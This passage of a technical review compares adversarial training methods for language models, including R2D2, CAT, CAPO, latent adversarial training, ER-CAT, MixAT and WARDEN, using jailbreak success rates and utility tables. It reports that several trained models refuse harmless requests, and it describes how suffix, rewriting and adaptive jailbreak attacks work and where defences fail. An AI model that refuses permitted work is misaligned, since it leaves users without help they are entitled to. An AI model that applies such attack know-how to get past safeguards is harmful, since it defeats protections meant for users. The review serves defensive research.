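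Every 50 iterations, R2D2 also resets a random 20% of the pool, or 36 cases, which restarts the search for those cases. Without resets, GCG would keep refining the same suffixes, and the model might learn to resist only a narrow set of suffixes.

Ge and colleagues, working on a similar idea at the time, generated new attacks four times during training. R2D2 updates some of its attacks at every iteration, so they stay closer to what would work on the current model.

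#### The three losses

Let f(t | x) be the probability that the model answers prompt x with the string t. GCG changes x to minimise

$$L_{\text{GCG}}=-\log f(t\mid x)$$

which means making the harmful opening as likely as possible. R2D2 then changes the weights to minimise the sum of three losses:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{away}}+L_{\text{toward}}+L_{\text{SFT}}$$

$$L_{\text{away}}=-\log\big(1-f(t\mid x)\big),\qquad L_{\text{toward}}=-\log f(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid x)$$

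Here t_refusal is a fixed refusal, and L_SFT is the ordinary loss for imitating good answers, calculated on harmless conversations from the UltraChat dataset.

The away loss makes the harmful opening less likely, but a model could have a low away loss while writing gibberish or a harmful answer that began differently. The toward loss trains the model to write a refusal instead. This also makes the harmful opening less likely, because if the refusal has a probability of 90%, the harmful opening can't have more than 10%. But a model that refused everything would have a low toward loss, so L_SFT trains the model to answer harmless prompts. L_SFT alone would produce a normal chat model that isn't specifically trained to refuse.

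R2D2's away loss resembles the harsher variant tried by Jain and colleagues, which ruined their model even after they reduced the share of harmful prompts from 20% to 10% and then 5%. R2D2 may have avoided this because its loss has a different form. Their method rewarded increasing −log f(t | x), which has no upper limit. Reducing the probability of a harmful answer from 1% to 0.01% adds as much reward as reducing it from 100% to 1%, so training keeps lowering the probability long after the model has stopped giving the answer. R2D2's away loss is about 2.3 when the harmful opening has a probability of 90% and only 0.01 when it has a probability of 1%, so the loss can barely fall further once an attack has clearly failed.

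The harmful target and the refusal are both openings of answers, so R2D2 mainly trains the first few tokens, where Qi and colleagues found that ordinary safety training already has most of its effect. R2D2 makes the model better at opening with a refusal, but neither loss teaches the model to stop partway through a harmful answer.

### What the search costs

Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, to find one GCG attack on a model with seven billion parameters. Running eight new searches in each of 500 iterations would mean 4,000 searches, or about 1,333 GPU-hours. The whole R2D2 run, including fine-tuning, took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours.

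R2D2 reduces the search itself even more. It takes 500 × 8 × 5 = 20,000 GCG steps in total, whereas 4,000 searches of the usual 500 steps each would take two million. If the 20 minutes cover 500 steps, R2D2's searching would need only about 13 GPU-hours. The rest of the 128 GPU-hours presumably went to fine-tuning and to time when some processors were idle.

This saving makes the attacks weaker. Each case comes up about 22 times during training, which would give it around 110 GCG steps if R2D2 never reset it. With resets, the average case ends the run about 50 steps into its latest search, a tenth of the usual number. The model therefore rarely trains on a fully optimised suffix. Judging by the results, it didn't need to, perhaps because the starting points were already good.

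Search times vary a lot with hardware and software. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the default version of GCG takes roughly two hours per prompt on a cluster of A100 and A6000 processors, with Llama 2 7B and Vicuna-13B as the targets. At that speed, 4,000 searches would take about 8,000 hours.

### Results by attack

Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to the base version of Mistral 7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions. They compared the result with Zephyr 7B, a chat model built on the same base, and with Llama 2. A fine-tuned Llama 2 13B judged the answers to most requests, and its judgments matched human labels for about 93% of the answers in a labelled set.

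GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against R2D2, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the models most resistant to GCG until then. The appendix gives slightly different figures, 5.5% and 32.5%, along with results for other attacks. AutoPrompt is an older method of searching for suffixes. AutoDAN starts from handwritten jailbreaks and evolves them, and PAP rewrites the request using persuasion techniques. In Stochastic Few-Shot, a language model writes new prompts based on its most promising earlier ones. TAP is a version of PAIR that explores several lines of rewriting at once. The first three columns of figures show attack success rates, and all figures are percentages.

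| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat | Reduction from Zephyr to R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5 | 5.5 | 32.5 | 92 |
| AutoPrompt | 60.5 | 5.5 | 15.3 | 91 |
| Handwritten templates | 66.0 | 13.6 | 0.8 | 79 |
| AutoDAN | 75.0 | 17.0 | 0.5 | 77 |
| Stochastic Few-Shot | 62.0 | 43.5 | 4.3 | 30 |
| PAP | 32.9 | 24.3 | 2.7 | 26 |
| PAIR | 58.8 | 48.0 | 9.3 | 18 |
| TAP | 66.5 | 60.8 | 9.3 | 9 |

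Every attack succeeds less often against R2D2 than against Zephyr, but the reduction ranges from 92% for GCG to 9% for TAP. Llama 2, whose developers had used handwritten attacks, does much better than R2D2 against every attack in the table except the two suffix searches.

Mazeika and colleagues attribute the small reductions to how these attacks differ from GCG, and suggest training on several kinds of attack. One relevant difference may be that PAIR, TAP and PAP reword the request, while GCG leaves it intact in front of the suffix and handwritten templates insert it word for word. Rewording isn't the whole explanation, because a simpler attack that asks a language model to write new prompts, without any search, succeeded only 7.2% of the time against R2D2.

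The average over all 16 tests hides this pattern. R2D2's average attack success rate is about 19%, compared with 63% for Zephyr. But seven of the tests are searches for suffixes, and R2D2 averages 2.7% on those and 31% on the other nine, which include plain requests. Llama 2 7B Chat averages 14% on the suffix searches and 4% on the rest. A benchmark with fewer suffix attacks would have made R2D2 look much worse. The paper ranks R2D2 third for average robustness, behind the two smaller Llama 2 models, but according to its appendix, Llama 2 70B is also ahead.

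#### When a suffix makes the model safer

The 5.5% for GCG is also an average over different kinds of request. Half of HarmBench's 400 text requests are standard ones, which make sense by themselves. A quarter are contextual, which means they refer to a passage of background material supplied with them, and a quarter ask for copyrighted text. The table shows success rates in per cent for the first two kinds. "Transferred GCG" uses suffixes that the researchers had computed on two Llama 2 models, including the Llama 2 7B in the table, and two Vicuna models.

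| Attack | R2D2, standard | R2D2, contextual | Llama 2 7B, standard | Llama 2 7B, contextual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 48.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| GCG | 0.0 | 21.0 | 34.5 | 58.0 |
| Transferred GCG | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.8 | 43.2 |
| PAIR | 57.5 | 67.0 | 7.5 | 19.0 |

Without any attack, the R2D2 model complied with 48% of the contextual requests. Adding a GCG suffix reduced that to 21%, and adding a suffix from another model reduced it to zero. On Llama 2, suffixes increased compliance, as an attacker would expect.

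The simplest explanation is that R2D2 trained the model to refuse prompts containing gibberish. Every harmful prompt in its training pool came from a GCG search, while the harmless conversations came from an ordinary dataset, so gibberish reliably indicated that the model should refuse. If this is correct, some of the protection against GCG resembles that of a perplexity filter, without the extra check. It would also explain why the model complies so often with contextual requests and fluent rewrites, which don't contain gibberish.

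Adding random strings to harmless questions could test this explanation. A model that has learned to refuse gibberish might also refuse a user who pastes in a licence key or a garbled error message.

#### Was it the search or the refusal training?

The comparison with Zephyr overstates what the search contributed. Zephyr's developers trained it to be helpful but not to avoid harmful answers, and it complied with 83% of the standard requests without any attack. R2D2 combined a search for attacks with the first refusal training its base model had received. Some of the improvement, especially on plain requests and handwritten templates, could have come from the refusal training alone.

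A better control would be the same model trained for the same number of steps on the same harmful requests without suffixes. The best available evidence that the search helps is the comparison with Llama 2, which refuses plain requests more firmly than R2D2 but which GCG still breaks much more often.

#### What the GCG result leaves open

When Mazeika and colleagues ran GCG directly on the R2D2 model, the search couldn't find suffixes that made the target string likely. This is good evidence that the training works as designed, because the attacker had full access to the new weights and wasn't just reusing old suffixes.

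It is weaker evidence that R2D2 would withstand an adaptive attack. GCG tries to raise the probability of a harmful opening, and R2D2's away loss lowers the probability of the same kind of opening. An attacker who knew this could search for a suffix that produces a different opening, or replace GCG's objective. The researchers argue that defences built into a model's weights are easier to test with existing attacks than defences around the model, which need attacks tailored to each system. Using existing attacks is a reasonable way to compare 33 models, but it doesn't rule out that an attack tailored to R2D2 would succeed.

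HarmBench also describes adversarial training on jailbreaks as different in kind from adversarial training on images, because an image classifier learns to give the same answer when its input changes slightly, while a language model learns to avoid certain outputs whatever the input. R2D2 falls well short of this, since the model still produces many of the forbidden outputs when another program rewords the request, as in PAIR and TAP.

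### The effect on utility

On MT-Bench, which scores answers in conversations on general subjects, the R2D2 model got 6.0. Mistral 7B Instruct, a chat model from the developer of the shared base model, got 6.5, and Zephyr got 7.3. Mazeika and colleagues prefer the comparison with Mistral because Zephyr had a stage of preference optimisation that the R2D2 model lacked.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of R2D2's adversarial training on MT-Bench scores. Mistral 7B Instruct was trained on different data, so the half-point gap could be larger or smaller than that effect. The natural control is Mistral's base model trained on UltraChat with the same code and no attacks. The scores do show that the model remained usable, but MT-Bench doesn't test for over-refusal.

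### Later training on searched text

#### Short training suffixes and long attacks

Defenders have to choose how long to make the suffixes they train on, while attackers can use suffixes as long as the model's input allows. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and Wang (2025) conclude that the training suffixes can be much shorter than the attack suffixes, because training on lengths proportional to √M is enough to defend against suffixes of length M. If attackers make their suffixes four times as long, defenders only have to double the length of theirs.

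The theoretical part of the argument concerns linear transformers, simplified relatives of the networks in language models. For these, Fu and colleagues proved an upper bound on the error under attack, which increases with

$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}$$

where M_test is the length of the attacker's suffix and M_train the length used in training. Training on 10 tokens and facing 25 gives a ratio of 0.5, and so does training on 20 tokens and facing 100. The result leaves out a constant factor, so it doesn't tell a developer that ten training tokens are enough against a suffix of 100.

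The team then trained real language models on suffix attacks and found that attacks succeeded clearly more often when this ratio was higher. This result supports the practical advice but is weaker evidence for the square root itself. Success rates would also correlate with the ratio under any other formula in which protection improves with longer training suffixes and declines with longer attacks.

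Length is also an imperfect measure of an attack's strength. Jain and colleagues pointed out that each extra token enlarges the space GCG must search, so with a fixed budget a longer suffix may do worse. When they made GCG avoid overly improbable suffixes, 10-token suffixes succeeded 52% of the time and 20-token suffixes only 32%. A model may therefore resist long suffixes partly because the search was too short.

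If the result holds more widely, it removes one reason for compute-heavy training, since a defender wouldn't have to find attacks as long as those that might be used against the model. However, the result applies only to suffixes. A PAIR prompt has no suffix whose length could go into the formula, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that longer or shorter training strings would help against it.

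#### Cheaper training, narrower tests

Training efficiency was still a concern in 2026. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) proposes a more efficient way to train models against suffixes. Its main tests use 100 samples and two attacks that each add ten tokens. One is GCG, run for ten rounds. The other replaces all ten tokens with random ones up to 500 times, without using information from earlier tries.

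The main evaluation leaves out PAIR and similar attacks because they use another language model to rewrite the whole input, which the training and theory don't cover. This is fair for testing the paper's own claims, but R2D2 did worst against rewriting attacks, and these tests leave open whether training that uses less compute has the same weakness. Ten rounds of GCG is also a weak test if a round corresponds to one of the 500 steps in the usual search, because a model that passes could still be vulnerable to a longer search.

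By then, other researchers had moved much of the search out of text. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) describes adversarial training as often impractical when it has to generate text attacks, and builds on continuous attacks instead. It also tests MixAT, which combines continuous attacks with some text attacks. On Zephyr 7B, GCG succeeded on 77.5% of requests against the undefended model and on none against the released MixAT model.

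Those figures come from 40 requests, none of them about copyright. GCG's success rate against R2D2 on HarmBench's non-copyright requests works out at 7%. If its true rate against MixAT were the same, 40 requests would still produce no successes about one time in 20, so the zero result is only modest evidence that MixAT is stronger against GCG.

Zhang and colleagues used so few requests because optimised attacks take a lot of computing time. GCG attacks on all 400 of HarmBench's text requests, at 20 minutes each, would take about 133 GPU-hours per model, slightly more than R2D2's training run. Testing 40 requests takes about 13 GPU-hours.

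## Training against perturbations inside the model

R2D2 made it practical to train on attack text found by search, but each step of its search still runs the model hundreds of times. Continuous attacks avoid this by changing the model's internal numerical representation of a prompt, without looking for text that would produce the change.

### Why this search needs less computation

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, usually a vector of a few thousand numbers. The gradient gives the direction in which to change each number, as it does for the pixels of an image. But the changed vector almost never matches a real token, so GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, then runs the model on hundreds of candidates to see which one helps. An attacker with access to the embeddings can instead move them in the direction of the gradient and repeat.

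In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) counted how many passes through the model each method's attack takes. R2D2's five GCG steps on one prompt take 2,570 passes, while their own attack takes 20, with two passes for each of its ten steps.

### Continuous adversarial training

The attack adds a small vector δᵢ to the embedding of each token in a harmful request x. If ŷ is the harmful answer the attacker wants, each step updates all of these vectors together:

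$$\delta \leftarrow \delta+\eta\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\log f(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\big),\qquad \lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\epsilon$$

Here η is the step size, and f(ŷ | x + δ) is the probability of the harmful answer given the changed embeddings. The radius ε limits how far each embedding can move. Xhonneux and colleagues say they set ε to between 5% and 10% of the average length of the model's embeddings, although their list of settings gives 30% for two models.

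They trained models in two ways. The first, CAT, uses what they call an unlikelihood loss, because it makes the harmful answer less likely. Like R2D2, it has terms for moving towards a refusal y, moving away from the harmful answer, and imitating good answers y_u to harmless prompts x_u:

$$L_{\text{CAT}}=-\tfrac12\log f(y\mid x+\delta)+\tfrac12\log f(\hat y\mid x+\delta)-\log f(y_u\mid x_u)$$

The middle term has no lower limit, like the loss that ruined Jain and colleagues' model in 2023. CAT flattens this term once log f(ŷ | x + δ) falls below about −5, a probability of 0.7%, so lowering the probability further barely reduces the loss. (The paper's formula flattens the loss above the cut-off instead, but the appendix describes the version that makes sense.) Xhonneux and colleagues also tried R2D2's away loss and couldn't find settings that produced a model both robust and useful.

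The second method, CAPO, is a form of preference optimisation and needs no harmless training data. It compares the model being trained, θ, with the original model, θ₀:

$$h=\log\frac{f_{\theta}(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{f_{\theta}(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid x)},\qquad L_{\text{CAPO}}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2. Under attack, the trained model should then favour the refusal over the harmful answer e² ≈ 7.4 times as strongly as the original model does without an attack. Overshooting the target increases the loss, which keeps the model fairly close to the original and discourages it from refusing everything. (The paper prints a minus sign in front of the square, which would reward missing the target.)

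#### Cost beside R2D2

Xhonneux and colleagues count about 166 million passes in a full training run for R2D2, 553,000 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. Their headline claim of 299 times less computation than R2D2 matches the figure for CAPO, while CAT uses about 708 times less.

Both ratios are probably too high, because the count uses the settings in R2D2's published code, which are 2,000 iterations with 32 harmful prompts in each. Mazeika and colleagues' paper gives 500 iterations with eight prompts, which would need only about 10 million passes for the search. That is still about 19 times CAPO's total and 44 times CAT's. CAT's 780 updates, at 3.2 seconds each, take about 42 minutes on one A100, while Mazeika and colleagues reported 128 GPU-hours for R2D2.

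#### Results by model and attack

The tests used the first 40 requests in HarmBench's test set, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The three attack columns show success rates as percentages. The next column shows the percentage of 40 harmless requests that each model answered, and MT-Bench is scored out of ten.

| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench |
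|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | None | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 97.5 | 8.1 |
| | CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 65 | 7.4 |
| | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 7.5 |
| Gemma 2B | None | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 100 | 5.8 |
| | CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 100 | 4.6 |
| | CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 100 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 | 6.7 |
| | CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 100 | 5.8 |
| Zephyr 7B | None | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 100 | 7.3 |
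| | CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 | 99 | 5.5 |
| | R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 42.5 | 5.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 42.5 | 10 | 0 | 97.5 | 6.3 |
| | CAT | 5 | 0 | 0 | 95 | 6.0 |

Training on perturbed embeddings greatly reduced GCG's success on every model, even though no GCG prompts appeared in training. The effect on PAIR was much less consistent. CAT lowered PAIR's success rate by 77.5 percentage points on Zephyr and 12.5 on Mistral, but did not lower it on Phi-3-Mini, where CAPO reduced it to zero. Because the test used only 40 requests, a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%.

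On Zephyr, R2D2 appears to resist PAIR less well than CAT does, though the paper gives PAIR's success rate against R2D2 as 40% in the text and 60% in the table. The higher figure fits better with Mazeika and colleagues' own result of 57.5% on HarmBench's standard requests. The comparison is also inexact because CAT started from the finished Zephyr chat model and R2D2 from its base model.

Xhonneux and colleagues also ran the control missing for R2D2, training Gemma and Phi-3-Mini with CAPO's loss but no perturbations. GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 on Phi-3-Mini, a change of one request in each case. The extra refusal training therefore had no measurable effect on GCG, and the perturbations account for the improvement. A single large attack step may be enough. It lowered GCG's success rate on Gemma by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 for the ten-step version,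 but reduced standard benchmark scores slightly more.

#### Refusals that benchmarks miss

R2D2 scores slightly higher than Zephyr on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but it answered fewer than half of a set of harmless requests. These were short commands, such as "Tell me a story", written in the same grammatical style as HarmBench's harmful requests. R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", so it appears to have learned to refuse commands partly because of their wording.

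Standard benchmarks can miss refusals of harmless requests. Testers usually run MMLU without the chat template, the formatting that marks where a user's message starts and ends, and a model trained to refuse in chat may answer normally without it. When Xhonneux and colleagues asked 5,700 MMLU questions with the template, R2D2 refused 308, Zephyr with CAT refused 217, and undefended Zephyr refused none. On the other models, CAT and CAPO caused at most 20 refusals each. CAT's advantage over R2D2 on Zephyr is therefore smaller on these questions than on the harmless commands.

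Polite phrasing also affected how models responded to harmful requests. On a set of politely reworded HarmBench requests, R2D2 answered 12.5%, Mistral with CAT answered 15%, and Zephyr with CAT answered none. CAPO raised Gemma's rate from 5% to 10%. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the judge had labeled some harmful answers as safe, so the true rates may be higher.

### Latent adversarial training

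The perturbation can also go deeper. Latent adversarial training changes the activations that pass between a model's layers. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), describe this by splitting the model in two. The first part, f, turns the text into activations, and the second, g, turns activations into an answer. Training then aims at

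$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i L\big(g_{\theta}(f_{\theta}(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

where δᵢ is the worst perturbation the search finds within a set size and yᵢ is the answer the model should give. The search uses projected gradient descent, which follows the gradient and pulls the perturbation back whenever it exceeds the limit. CAT's attack corresponds to the case where f does nothing but look up embeddings.

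An earlier version by Casper and colleagues (2024) was untargeted. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, its attack made the correct answer less likely without aiming for any particular harmful one. Training with this version sometimes helped models forget triggers that an attacker had planted in their training data. Sheshadri and colleagues' targeted version trains on harmful prompts paired with a good and a bad answer, and the attack pushes the model towards the bad one. It also uses separate harmless examples to keep the model useful.

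The choice of layer changes what the model trains against. A small change to an embedding stays close to one token's meaning. By the middle layers, the model has combined information from the whole prompt, so a change of similar size could alter how the model interprets the request, perhaps as a role-play does. Latent training might therefore help against semantic jailbreaks, but this argument alone doesn't establish that it does.

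Perturbing deeper layers also has disadvantages. The layers before the perturbation never process attacked activations, and those after it have less room to correct them. A perturbation just before the output could almost determine the answer, and training against it would teach the model little about recognising harmful requests. Activations also differ in size from layer to layer, so the same limit on perturbation size can allow a weak attack at one layer and a strong attack at another. The search does take less compute at deeper layers, since the layers before the perturbation have to run only once per prompt.

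### Why training on impossible inputs helps against real ones

Users could produce almost none of these perturbed inputs, because the vocabulary is finite and a slightly moved embedding nearly always falls between the embeddings of real tokens. Most real attacks also fall outside the set of perturbations used in training. CAT makes only small changes to the embeddings of tokens already in the prompt, whereas GCG adds 20 new tokens and PAIR rewrites the request. The min-max formula therefore does not guarantee robustness to either attack.

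One possible explanation is that a suffix works by shifting the model's internal representation of a harmful request towards that of a request it would answer. A continuous attack makes similar shifts more directly, so training against such attacks would increase the shift needed to turn a refusal into an answer, whatever text produces it. Harmful answers would become harder to reach but remain available. Consistent with this, Xhonneux and colleagues broke every trained model when they removed the limit on the perturbation's size.

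They also compared versions of Gemma and found that resistance to continuous attacks correlated with resistance to GCG at 0.99. The reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that they used only four models, which makes the correlation less impressive than it sounds.

#### A theory based on linear regression

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) studies the puzzle in a model simple enough to solve, one that does linear regression. Each prompt contains N examples of a rule, each pairing a point xᵢ with the value w·xᵢ, followed by a new point whose value the model must predict. Because w differs between prompts, the model has to infer it from the examples, which is called in-context learning.

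The model first multiplies each point by an embedding matrix W and then applies one layer of linear attention, a simplified version of the mechanism in real language models. During training, an attacker moves each embedded example by up to ε. At test time, the attacker can't touch the embeddings and instead changes the last M original examples by up to ρ each, as a stand-in for a suffix. The expected error R under this second attack satisfies

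$$R\;\le\;O\!\left(\frac{\big(1+M\rho^2/N^2\big)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

The σᵢ are the singular values of W, which measure how much W stretches the input in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. The radius ε appears only in the denominator, so if W stays the same, training with a larger ε lowers the bound on the error caused by attacks on the original inputs.

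This shows that protection can pass from embeddings to inputs in at least one setting. But the result is an upper limit on the error, and lowering the limit needn't lower the error. The last term also stays constant however large ε becomes. This matters because, in Fu and Wang's solution for the trained model, predictions shrink towards zero as ε grows with W fixed. A model that predicts zero for every prompt is impossible to attack and has a constant error, much like a language model that refuses everything.

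Fu and Wang's theoretical setting differs considerably from real models. They solve a substitute for the original training problem, from a special starting point, and their attacker causes numerical errors instead of harmful answers. They argue that the embedding steps are alike, since a language model's token lookup is also a matrix multiplication. Even so, the bound isn't useful for choosing the radius, because at the ε = 0.05 they used on real models, ε⁴ is about 0.000006, which would hardly affect the bound unless σ_min were similarly small.

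The evidence from real models is also unclear on this point. Xhonneux and colleagues report in their main text that larger radii made Gemma more robust and less useful, but they describe the opposite trend in their appendix. Either way there was a trade-off, and Gemma scored zero on MMLU at its most robust.

### ER-CAT

The bound is smaller when W has neither very large nor very small singular values. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty to CAT for differences between the singular values of a language model's embedding matrix:

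$$L_{\text{ER-CAT}}=L_{\text{CAT}}+\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$$

where σ̄ is their average and β sets the strength of the penalty. They tested the method on 100 harmful requests, half from HarmBench and half from AdvBench, trying each jailbreak prompt five times and averaging the results. BEAST, GCQ and Zhu's AutoDAN are suffix attacks, and DeepInception wraps the request in nested fictional scenes. Utility is the share of AlpacaEval answers that a judge preferred to those of an older OpenAI model, adjusted for length. All figures are percentages.

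| Model | Training | GCG | BEAST | GCQ | Zhu's AutoDAN | DeepInception | PAIR | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | None | 84.6 | 81.8 | 75.0 | 14.8 | 39.8 | 64.4 | 76.9 |
| | CAT | 12.6 | 14.4 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 7.8 | 36.7 |
| | ER-CAT | 16.4 | 16.2 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 8.2 | 16.0 | 65.1 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 74.6 | 65.8 | 69.8 | 43.0 | 49.8 | 56.0 | 91.0 |
| | CAT | 7.4 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 12.2 | 15.8 |
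| | ER-CAT | 7.6 | 6.6 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 16.2 | 29.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 41.0 | 18.2 | 5.6 | 7.2 | 30.8 | 24.2 | 86.7 |
| | CAT | 23.6 | 17.2 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 13.4 | 67.5 |
| | ER-CAT | 15.6 | 10.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 11.2 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 37.6 | 41.8 | 86.0 |
| | CAT | 3.4 | 4.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 45.7 |
| | ER-CAT | 2.4 | 9.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.8 | 29.7 |
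| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 71.2 | 71.6 | 59.8 | 15.6 | 58.5 | 46.2 | 91.1 |
| | CAT | 20.6 | 21.2 | 17.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 15.2 | 77.1 |
| | ER-CAT | 16.8 | 15.4 | 6.6 | 0 | 1.4 | 13.6 | 74.1 |
| Gemma 2B | None | 41.8 | 37.2 | 10.6 | 4.0 | 15.4 | 21.0 | 64.0 |
| | CAT | 18.0 | 11.2 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 41.8 |
| | ER-CAT | 16.0 | 10.4 | 6.2 | 1.6 | 0 | 3.6 | 40.4 |

ER-CAT preserved much more of Vicuna's utility than CAT did, and it made Llama 2 harder to attack with almost the same utility. On Llama 3.1, ER-CAT reduced utility by 16 points more than CAT did, with little change in robustness. Fu and Wang do not discuss this result.

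These differences may not be due to the penalty, because Fu and Wang also lowered the weight on the adversarial part of the loss, from 0.5 in CAT to 0.1 in ER-CAT. A lower weight would by itself tend to preserve utility and let more attacks through, which is what happened on Vicuna and Mistral. Running CAT with a weight of 0.1 would separate the effect of the weight from that of the penalty.

Changing the strength of the penalty, β, had no clear effect either. On Vicuna, GCG succeeded 12% of the time with β = 0.4, 30% with 0.6 and 17% with 0.8. These differences look like variation between training runs, and they are larger than most of the gaps between CAT and ER-CAT. Fu and Wang suggest that their optimiser, AdamW, hides the effect of β by rescaling gradients. This explanation is incomplete at best, because AdamW cancels a change in the scale of the whole loss, while β changes the balance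 between the loss's parts.

In Fu and Wang's test, CAT lowered Mistral's utility score, a win rate, from 91% to 15.8%, whereas Xhonneux and colleagues had found a modest drop on MT-Bench for an earlier version of the model. CAT also stopped far more PAIR prompts on Mistral in Fu and Wang's test than in Xhonneux and colleagues' test. Some of that apparent protection may be lost ability, because a model that answers badly in general will also answer harmful requests badly. Fu and Wang didn't test over-refusal separately, so the low win rate could reflect refusals or poor answers.

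### MixAT and WARDEN

Perturbed embeddings may miss some of what real attacks do. MixAT, which Dékány, Balauca and colleagues introduced in 2025, addresses this by also training on text attacks, in the form of paraphrased harmful prompts. Zhang and colleagues report that its running time is close to that of CAT. In their 40-request test on Zephyr, GCG succeeded 15% of the time against the released CAT model and never against MixAT. On Llama 3 8B, it succeeded 2.5% of the time against CAT and 12.5% against MixAT. Both models answered 97.5% of the harmless commands on Zephyr, while on Llama 3 MixAT answered 90% and CAT 85%.

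Zhang and colleagues' own method, WARDEN (2026), leaves the attacks alone and changes how much each training example counts. CAT, CAPO and MixAT average the loss over all adversarial examples, so a few that the model handles badly can get lost among many that it handles well. WARDEN replaces the average with

$$\lambda r+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\right)$$

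Here Lᵢ is the loss on example i, r limits how unequal the example weights can be, and κ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The formula gives each example a weight proportional to e^{Lᵢ/(λ+κ)}. Suppose two examples have losses of 1 and 3. If λ + κ is 10, the harder one gets 55% of the weight, and if it is 1, the harder one gets 88%. One version of WARDEN learns λ along with the model's parameters, and the other recalculates the best value at every step.

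The table gives each method's results, in per cent, first without WARDEN and then with the version of WARDEN that learns λ. Zhang and colleagues retrained the CAT and CAPO models but used released MixAT models.

| Model (GCG with no defence) | Method | GCG | AutoDAN | Handwritten | Plain request | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B (77.5) | CAT | 22.5 → 12.5 | 2.5 → 0 | 2.5 → 0.5 | 2.5 → 2.5 | 90 → 100 |
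| | CAPO | 22.5 → 12.5 | 30 → 22.5 | 13 → 24 | 25 → 20 | 97.5 → 55 |
| | MixAT | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 2.5 → 0 | 2.5 → 0 | 97.5 → 100 |
| Mistral 7B (87.5) | CAT | 32.5 → 17.5 | 2.5 → 0 | 2.5 → 2.5 | 2.5 → 2.5 | 100 → 95 |
| | CAPO | 55 → 52.5 | 25 → 27.5 | 29 → 19.5 | 67.5 → 55 | 97.5 → 95 |
| Llama 2 7B (32.5) | CAT | 32.5 → 22.5 | 5 → 7.5 | 2.5 → 1 | 2.5 → 0 | 97.5 → 97.5 |
| | CAPO | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 85 → 97.5 |
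| Llama 3 8B (10) | CAT | 22.5 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 2.5 → 0 | 100 → 65 |
| | MixAT | 12.5 → 5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 90 → 100 |

WARDEN lowered GCG's success rate in most cases where the rate wasn't already low. On Mistral, CAPO worked better when λ was recalculated at each step, which cut the average attack success rate over the four tests from 44.1% to 20.6%, compared with 38.6% when λ was learned. On Zephyr, recalculating λ brought the average down to 12.1%, but the model answered only 47.5% of harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues present Llama 3's fall to answering 65% of harmless requests as the main case of over-refusal, although Zephyr answered fewer with both versions of CAPO.

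The improvements are hard to judge because CAT's own results varied so much. On Llama 3, GCG succeeded 2.5% of the time against the released CAT model and 22.5% against the retrained one. WARDEN's rate of zero is therefore a large improvement over the retrained model but a negligible one over the released model. On Llama 2, neither CAT model gave much protection, with GCG success rates of 30% and 32.5%, compared with 32.5% for the undefended model. Xhonneux and colleagues had reported that CAT reduced the rate from 42.5% to 5%.

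The tests also left out PAIR, which had been the most effective attack against CAT on Mistral and Phi-3-Mini. WARDEN can give more weight to the hardest examples in its training data, but it can't add kinds of attack that are missing from that data, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

### A trial in which ordinary text worked better

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) reported that continuous attacks did not help defend Llama 3.1 8B against prompt injection. In prompt injection, unlike in a jailbreak, the user is honest and the harmful instruction is planted in what the model reads. The model should ignore that instruction and finish the user's task, so a stock refusal would be a failure.

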